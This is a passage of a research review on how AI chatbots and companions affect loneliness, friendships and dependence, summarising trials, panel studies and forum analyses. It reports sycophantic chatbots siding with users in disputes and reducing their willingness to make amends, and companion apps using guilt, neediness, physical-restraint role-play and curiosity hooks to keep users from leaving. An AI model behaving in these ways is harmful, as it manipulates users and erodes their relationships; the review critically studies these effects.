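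Some participants nevertheless believed that Replika had helped. Those who saw it as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with friends and family. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their social health scores. They may have noticed benefits that the questionnaire didn't measure, or people who liked Replika may have overestimated how much it helped them. In either case, it would be unwise to rely on users' own accounts of whether a companion has made them less lonely.

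*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the largest of these trials, in which a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to nine conditions for four weeks. The conditions combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked). The assigned condition had no significant effect on loneliness, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and socialised less.

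The abstract of this trial changed between versions, so readers may find a different account of it elsewhere. The first version, from March 2025, said that voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness compared with text, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. It also said that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The later version reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. News coverage, including the 404 Media article, has continued to repeat the earlier wording, but the later version is the one to rely on.

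All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a month with ChatGPT left people more or less lonely than a month without it. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold AI has the same limitation.

The finding about heavy use has a different problem, because the researchers did not decide who would use the chatbot heavily. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang is wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm. A participant having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more because of it.

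### Does loneliness come first?

This is the problem of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. If lonely people seek out chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness or reduce it slightly. Similarly, people in hospital are sicker than people at home mostly because illness put them there.

With data from a panel study, researchers can partly untangle the two directions by fitting a cross-lagged panel model. Suppose the surveys take place in January and May. In its simplest form, the model has one equation for each outcome, and the first is:

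*loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January*

The second equation predicts chatbot use in May from use and loneliness in January. The model's name refers to the delayed paths that cross from one variable to the other. If *b* is positive, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier by May. Loneliness in January can't easily explain that result, because the equation already accounts for it. Stricter versions of the model also compare each person with their own average, to remove stable differences between people.

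Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for 12 months to test whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

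Folk and Dunn found that people who felt lonelier went on to use chatbots more, but whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how they measured it. People who increased their chatbot use went on to feel more emotionally isolated, according to a single question about the previous four months. However, chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected on a broader measure of people's general sense of social connection.

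The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is fairly consistent, but the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on which measure one trusts. Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the measures should be expected to differ, because a sense of being connected to others is a stable part of how people see themselves. A few months of chatbot use would be more likely to affect a changeable feeling such as isolation.

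That is plausible, but the result could also come from measurement error. A single question measures loneliness less precisely than a longer scale, so the model may not fully adjust for how lonely people already were in January. Some of that earlier loneliness could then look like an effect of the chatbot. The single-question result may also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

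As in any panel study, an event such as a quarrel with a close friend could have raised both chatbot use and isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, including moving home, break-ups and becoming a parent, and none was followed by more chatbot use. This makes it less likely that an outside event explains the link, but doesn't rule it out, because no list can cover every quarrel or illness.

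The effects in both directions were small and about equal, Folk told 404 Media. He thinks the pattern is "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but advises against calling it a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be driving both chatbot use and loneliness. His caution seems right, because if use and loneliness had strongly increased each other, social use of chatbots might also have risen over the year, and on average it did not change significantly.

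### What momentary relief means for lasting loneliness

As Dunn's comparison with potato chips suggests, people can feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot in the evening and still be lonelier by the end of the year. Chips reduce hunger, but someone who lived on them would be badly nourished. The short experiments measured how people felt just after a conversation, while the year-long survey measured how isolated they had felt over several months, including the time they weren't talking to a chatbot.

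Relief from loneliness could cause lasting harm only if it changed what people do next. Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company because it is unpleasant. A chatbot that eases it every evening could make them less likely to call a friend. Folk favours a similar explanation, in which people talk to an AI instead of to someone who would have been more rewarding. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, links sustained companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell modestly when people gave up AI assistants, which also fits, though most participants had used AI mainly for work.

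One result from Guingrich and Graziano's trial suggests that Replika didn't satisfy people's need for company. When asked how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, Replika users scored higher than people playing word games, at 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after one week. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant by the end of the third. The questions didn't specify human company, so the chatbot may have encouraged people to seek out others, made them notice what they lacked or made them want more of the chatbot.

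Whether a companion helps also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Someone who is housebound or awake at three in the morning may otherwise be alone, much like the group that sat alone for 15 minutes and became lonelier. In that situation, even relief that is gone by the next day is worth having. For a new student living among other new students, the alternative is more like contact with a classmate, as in Li and colleagues' trial, so the student gives up more by spending an evening with the chatbot.

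## Does confiding in AI change relationships with other people?

Talking to a chatbot could weaken friendships in two ways. First, it could take up time that would have gone on a phone call, or answer the question that would have prompted one (social displacement). If this happens, people should see fewer friends or spend less time with them. Second, it could raise people's expectations of their friends. Someone who has got used to always feeling understood by a chatbot may start to find their friends slow, distracted or critical, and should then be less satisfied with the same amount of company.

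### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, the longest study of displacement among companion users, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. It measured engagement by how far the chatbots had become part of participants' daily lives, whether participants used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. In the second survey, participants also reported how much time a day they had recently spent with other people in person.

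More engaged users spent less time with people (standardised β = −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.15 for self-disclosure and −0.14 for companionship). People who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β of about 0.14). Multiplying the two links gives an association of about −0.02 between chatbot use and well-being through in-person contact. Even if both links were causal, a large difference in chatbot use would make a barely noticeable difference to well-being by this route.

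These links may not be causal. The analysis treats in-person contact as a mediator, meaning that chatbot use might affect well-being by changing how much contact people have in person. That would require chatbot use to change first, then contact, then well-being. But all three measurements come from the second survey, and they would look much the same if the order were different. For example, a person who becomes depressed may stop going out and then talk to chatbots because they are at home. The statistical model assumes the direction of the links and estimates their strength, so its results can't show that the direction is wrong.

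The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier, which helps, but the first survey didn't ask about in-person contact, so heavy users may always have seen few people. The well-being score also overlaps with the mediator, because three of its six questions concern loneliness, belonging and support from others.

Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant association with well-being in the second (β between −0.03 and −0.04) once the model included current use. An association would be expected if chatbot use gradually reduced well-being. The researchers also estimated use between the surveys by combining the two measurements. Estimated use was still negatively associated with well-being, but the association weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. This could mean the harm from chatbots is short-lived, or that people turn to chatbots when they are already feeling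 low.

### Two weeks without AI

In their deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of timing by randomly assigning people to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Besides the fall in loneliness (0.10 standard deviations), the two-week group reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18) and more social support (0.10). In daily surveys they also reported interacting with more people, and the difference from the one-day group grew over the two weeks. According to the paper's abstract, they spent more time socialising as well. The average difference in time was not quite significant (p = 0.08), although it also grew over the two weeks.

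Mood and general well-being did not change. Nor did working hours, so people don't seem to have found time for company by working less.

These results are surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but only 7.7% of the two-week group's written comments mentioned turning to people for something they would normally have asked an AI. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. In experiments, people who gave up social media also socialised more offline, so some of the benefit may come from using screens less.

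The size of the effect is provisional. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, but the effect they found on loneliness was only a third of that, and studies that only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have made the groups less comparable, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see people. On the other hand, about a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group broke the ban, which would make the measured effect too small.

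Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. The two-week group also reported using AI less, but the usage records that some people shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps people had kept up the contacts they made during the experiment.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. Replika users were no more likely than players to say that their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships. This does not rule out that chatbots displace contact with other people, because the word games took just as much time and could have displaced the same phone call.

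### Whom people want to confide in

Displacement could also begin with a change in preference, before people start seeing each other less. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial of 981 people were asked at the start and end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT each day, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

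Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do it again. Shi and colleagues compare this to confiding in a colleague again because they responded kindly the first time. They interpret the result as a shift away from confiding in people, but the data don't establish this. Participants answered a question about their preferences, and the researchers did not check whether they later told their friends less. After a month of paid conversations, AI was also the most familiar option when participants answered. Google DeepMind's five-day trial, in which comfort with human advisers fell in two of the three groups, also measured only what people said they would feel comfortable doing.

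### An AI that always understands

The best evidence that AI can make people expect more of human company comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Its five studies involved 3,075 people in total, and most compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Both chatbots used the same GPT-4o model and the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies before the user saw them.

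In an early study, 228 participants were asked about a personal situation. They wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical information equally from both. In the next study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more understanding and validation than the neutral one, but no more information. The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave people what they normally look for in friends and family.

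A further 592 people named someone they would usually go to for advice, discussed a problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18), as would be expected if the chatbot had raised their standards. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). This is closer to displacement, since someone who feels finished with a problem has less reason to call a friend about it.

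The three-week trial tested for lasting changes by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, and it kept no memory between conversations. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = −0.03).

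Satisfaction was lower although the amount of company was unchanged, as one would expect if the AI had raised people's standards. Another result supports this interpretation. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, so it seems that friends were just as understanding but compared less favourably with the AI.

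This mediation analysis has some of the weaknesses of the Character.AI one, because the researchers randomised the chatbot and not the feeling of being understood. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers listed in advance but did not make one of the study's main tests. The difference of 0.19 points is between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The researchers tracked satisfaction every week, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell from the reported comparison whether the sycophantic version made people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. The neutral version might instead have made its users slightly more satisfied.

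Sycophancy was also unusually likely to have an effect because the conversations centred on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Flattery about a holiday itinerary would probably have less effect.

In the final study, 500 participants had a conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often valued its objectivity. Each conversation lasted only three turns, and some people who enjoy agreement at first may tire of it.

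### When an AI takes the user's side in a quarrel

An agreeable confidant could also damage a relationship directly, by persuading someone that they have nothing to apologise for. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

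In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how strongly they felt they should apologise, try to make things better and change aspects of themselves. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.49 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others (about 10%). The effect was two to three times larger when people only imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. These participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

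According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 0.49 points are therefore the difference between the effects of a chatbot told to approve of the user's actions and one told to condemn them. Some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the sycophantic chatbot.

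Ibrahim and colleagues wondered whether people in their three-week trial had become less satisfied with others because the AI had turned them against the people they quarrelled with. Their additional study of 1,099 people did include a neutral chatbot for comparison. After a single conversation, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one.

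The studies measured different outcomes, so they don't show that the harm disappears with a fair comparison. Someone can become less willing to apologise because they decide they were right, without blaming the other person any more than before. Cheng and colleagues also explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If that happened in the later study, both of its chatbots would have reassured people, and the difference between them would be small. A trial with all three kinds of reply, measuring both blame and willingness to apologise, could resolve this. There is good evidence that an AI's verdict on a quarrel affects how willing people are to make amends, but much less evidence about how much ordinary chatbots change what people would have decided alone.

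The alternative to confiding in a chatbot may be confiding in a friend, and friends take sides too. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, sycophantic replies reduced willingness to make amends about as much among participants who believed a person had written the reply as among those who knew it came from an AI. Unearned agreement is a problem whoever provides it, but a chatbot is always available to agree and has usually heard only one side.

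### Help with other people

Some people use AI to get on better with others. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who ask AI how to communicate. About half said that it had little or no effect on their relationships. The other half said that it helped, including one man who said he had a girlfriend thanks to AI. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples answered a chatbot's questions in a shared conversation. Some said that the chatbot helped them step back from a tense situation and see it more broadly.

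As with the Replika users, these are people's own impressions, which may overstate the benefit. The shared chatbot is still a useful case because both partners were present, so it could hardly replace a conversation between them, and neither partner could sway its responses with a one-sided account.

### Would small effects add up?

After two or three weeks, most of the effects on everyday social life are between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. A drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction is equivalent to about one person in five lowering their answer by one step. A change this small would be hard to notice in a friend, but it would matter if it grew each month, or if it affected hundreds of millions of people at once, as Ibrahim and colleagues warn.

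The evidence is mixed on whether these effects grow over time. In a trial comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, people with the sycophantic version were more inclined to seek its advice, relative to that of friends and family. This difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-off change than a gradual one. But participants' feeling that the AI understood them kept rising, and rose faster with the sycophantic version. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. That fits a gradual change in habits, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Over a full year, the Character.AI panel showed little sign that earlier use had a delayed effect, and the year-long loneliness panel showed only small effects.

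Larger trials can at least estimate effects of this size precisely. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults from CESifo, a Munich-based economics research network. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Four weeks is still short compared with how long friendships can last.

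Trials that randomise individuals also miss any effect on the people around them. When someone takes a problem to an AI, a friend loses the chance to help and perhaps a reason to confide something in return. *Living with AI Companions* raises this possibility but does not test it. A person who gives up AI alone can call their friends more often, but those friends may still take their own problems to ChatGPT. An experiment that asks individuals to stop using AI could therefore underestimate the effect of a whole social circle using it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign entire friendship groups or student residences to go without AI.

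## Can people become dependent on an AI, and what happens when it is taken away?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is different from enjoying it every evening. In a month-long trial, mild signs of dependence grew as enjoyment faded. Users who have lost an AI companion sometimes describe much stronger dependence, but nobody knows how common that is.

### How liking and wanting come apart

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge used the difference between liking and wanting to explain drug addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain more responsive to cues that predict the drug, such as the sight of a lighter, so a person can come to want the drug more without liking it more.

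Fading enjoyment becomes a warning sign when a person needs something more and more but gets no other benefit from it. Couples also lose their early excitement, as Kirk and colleagues point out, but a good relationship gives them more support as it matures.

### A month with a warmer or colder AI

Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to look for this pattern. They needed to control exactly how relationship-seeking the AI was, and a persona prompt would not have been reliable enough, since a participant can undo it by asking the chatbot to "act more like a tool". The pattern that they added to the model's internal activity instead is called a steering vector:

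*new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector*

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. The multiplier λ sets the vector's strength. At +1 the model jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and expresses keen interest in the user. At −1 it is formal and distant, and at 0 it behaves as usual. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday.

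The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In separate tests at slightly more extreme settings, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

Over the month, the warmer versions (λ above 0) lost most of their 11-point lead in how engaging people found them. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm AI, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold AI, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

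The researchers measured wanting by asking participants each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, though that difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. The trial is therefore better evidence that people mind losing a warm AI than that their need for it grows steadily.

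Participants felt less and less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, and this happened more quickly with the warmer versions. The table shows other differences between groups, in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold AI | Personal compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
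| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

What people talked about affected their reliance on the AI more than how warm it was. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and using its advice or information. It was higher for personal topics than for political ones, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. Someone who takes their problems to a fairly businesslike assistant every day might therefore find it hard to do without.

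Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5). People found the warmest version less appealing and became less attached to it, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed excessive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like their model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the level at which people become most attached.

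The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they announced that they would shut down the AI's servers, and participants could either say goodbye or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Some were probably being polite. On average, participants did not say goodbye to the warmer versions significantly more often than to the colder ones.

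### No better off after a month

Warmth did not improve people's emotional health, a score that mainly covered wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The difference between the warmer and colder versions of the AI was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny effect over one month. As with loneliness, the benefits were brief. The warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this boost shrank over the month.

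People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated UK policy (0.06 standard deviations). To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the 1,506 people in their single-conversation study. The personal group was no worse off than these people, while the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. Confiding in an AI may therefore have taken up time people could have spent on something more beneficial, without harming them directly.

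However, this is the comparison without random assignment. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool and adjusted for earlier health, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ in other ways from people who sign up for a single conversation. The same problem affects the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation.

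### What a number needed to harm of 23 means

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, because averages can hide differences between individuals. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but became less sad when conversations ended. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming.

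They then calculated a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who would have to receive one treatment instead of another for one extra person to be harmed:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with warm AI − risk with cold AI)*

The result was 23, meaning that about one more person in every 23, or about 4 in every 100, showed the dependence pattern with warm AI than with cold. The published odds ratio implies a rise from roughly 21 in 100 to 25. Personal topics had a similar effect compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm AI and personal topics, the result was 11, or about 9 more people in every 100 than among those who had neither.

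"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, because someone counts as showing the pattern if their enjoyment fell slightly and their sadness rose slightly, even if neither change affected their life. The result also partly repeats the earlier finding that warm AI started out more appealing and then lost some of that appeal. Enjoyment would therefore have fallen for more of its users even if warmth had no effect on wanting.

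The tests were also one-sided, meaning that they looked only for an increase in risk. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, so the result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline, while the combined result (p = 0.002) would still be convincing. The most reliable conclusion is that warmth and personal conversation together make this pattern more common than it is with a colder AI, rather than with no AI.

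### Seeing the AI as a friend, or as conscious

Warmth had some of its largest effects on what people thought the AI was. Participants still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but the warmer versions moved their ratings 14 points towards "friend". Warmer versions also raised ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 11 points.

Kirk and colleagues asked separately whether AI seems conscious and whether it really is. Warm AI raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious, have feelings and are aware of themselves by 4.9 points, though most people still doubted it at the end. The change is notable because the questions concerned AI assistants in general, not just the one in the trial.

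Earlier research could not tell whether seeing a mind in an AI makes people fond of it or results from that fondness. In this trial, researchers randomly assigned how warmly the AI acted, and warmth increased both attachment and the impression that the AI had a mind. The trial can't show whether either effect led to the other.

People who had a single conversation with a warm AI showed no significant change in their beliefs about consciousness. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these beliefs shift only with repeated exposure. But they questioned this group a month after the conversation, whereas they questioned the daily users at the end of their last session, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded.

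Memory of past conversations had almost no effect on attachment, and it did little for enjoyment or wellbeing. It made the AI seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points) and more like a friend (by 3 points). Participants clearly noticed the memory, but those whose AI had no memory also thought warm versions remembered more than cold ones, by 13 points. A friendly manner may give people much of the feeling of being known, which would help explain why real memory adds so little.

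### Is it addiction?

Many researchers use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of six signs of behavioural addiction. The signs are that the activity dominates a person's life (salience), they use it to change their mood, they need more of it over time (tolerance), they feel bad without it (withdrawal), it causes conflict with other people or goals, and they relapse after trying to stop.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for possible signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 exchanges between users and companions, sort them by the AI's role, such as friend, coach or romantic partner, and mark any of these signs. Using the AI to change mood was the most common sign, appearing in 38% of exchanges with AI romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with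 AI coaches (25%), so the signs were not limited to romantic relationships, though people who want a coach may be quicker to notice that they are neglecting their goals.

These percentages describe exchanges that people chose to post about, so they can't show what share of users are addicted. The threshold for counting something as a sign of addiction was also low. One user sent a companion a photo of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work, which the researchers count as two signs. They relabel tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", although someone can be very attached to a companion without needing ever more of it. In a small check, the model's labels for addiction signs agreed with human readers 80% of the time. That tests how accurately the model labels posts, and Agarwal and colleagues say the labels are not diagnoses.

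Even with better data, the first two signs would be weak evidence of addiction, because people also listen to music to change their mood, and new parents think about little except their baby. The signs that separate addiction from enthusiasm are continued use despite serious harm and repeated failure to stop. The four-week trial tested neither, because it paid people to keep using the AI and then ended.

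Kirk and colleagues also hesitate to call what they found addiction. They note that larger doses of a drug usually create more dependence, whereas their warmest AI created less than the moderately warm one. This is not a strong argument, because warmth is a quality of the AI, not an amount of use. People might find a very warm AI off-putting and still become addicted to a less warm one. Hours of use would be a closer equivalent of a dose. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, heavier users reported more emotional dependence, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the heavier use may not have caused the dependence.

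They argue more persuasively that, because a month of AI use did not clearly harm health, the more likely problem for most people is that it takes time from better things, as heavy phone use does. "Dependence" is a better word than "addiction" for the average changes in the trial, which were mild. Some people may meet the stricter definition of addiction, including Reddit users who describe trying and failing to quit, but researchers would need clinical interviews to establish that and representative surveys to count them.

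### Companions that resist a goodbye

A companion can also keep people using it by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. In three sets of chatbot records, users did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Some companions acted hurt, demanded an answer or protested that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted that they had something more to say, or described physically holding the user back.

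Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's often quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; with all six apps it would be 31%. The audit can't establish that companies designed these replies to retain users. On apps with many characters, a character may cling to the user because someone wrote it as a possessive boyfriend.

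De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people chat to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imagined app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to a goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
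|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a neutral farewell did, though even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. People spent much of that extra conversation trying to leave. Among 250 participants who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, over 40% were polite, and some reassured the chatbot.

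The hint worked by making people curious about what the AI would say next. In a third experiment, it raised their curiosity but not their expectation that continuing would be enjoyable. This resembles wanting without liking, within a single conversation. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a bond with the AI.

The hint was the most effective reply and among the least resented. People were angry when the companion grabbed them and put off when it acted needy, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to avoid both replies. The hint made people no more likely to say they would abandon the app, so the company has no such reason to avoid it.

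None of these experiments tested whether manipulative farewells make people dependent. The participants were new to the companions they talked to, and guilt had no measurable effect on how long they stayed. Guilt may have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year and feels responsible for it.

### When Replika changed

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Chatbots that had played users' lovers the day before now replied to advances with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

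*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, before and after the app removed erotic roleplay. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022, and it also fell around another Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons are good evidence that removing the feature changed the mood of the forums.

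The posts are weaker evidence about individual users, and they do not show that the typical user's mental health got worse. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. Posts became about four times as frequent after the change, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If these percentages refer to the same set of posts, there were about 4 posts about mental health before the change and 63 after it. Some of the people who wrote them may have been in real danger, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

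In a survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn Replika more than other technology but less than a pet (64 against 75 on a 100-point scale). They expected to be no more disappointed by losing it than by losing their favourite app, so Replika differed in the grief they expected rather than in general annoyance. However, these users came from Replika's official online communities, and people often misjudge how they will feel after a loss.

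Most of Replika's functions still worked after the update. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. People judge identity largely by personality and moral character, which is why relatives of someone with dementia may feel they have lost the person before the person dies. Users may also feel that a partner has rejected them when a companion suddenly turns cold.

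### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, with GPT-5. Most users lost access to GPT-4o without warning, and some felt they had lost someone they knew. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

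The second withdrawal was permanent but came with two weeks' notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

Two studies analysed the protest on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice, whatever they felt about the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

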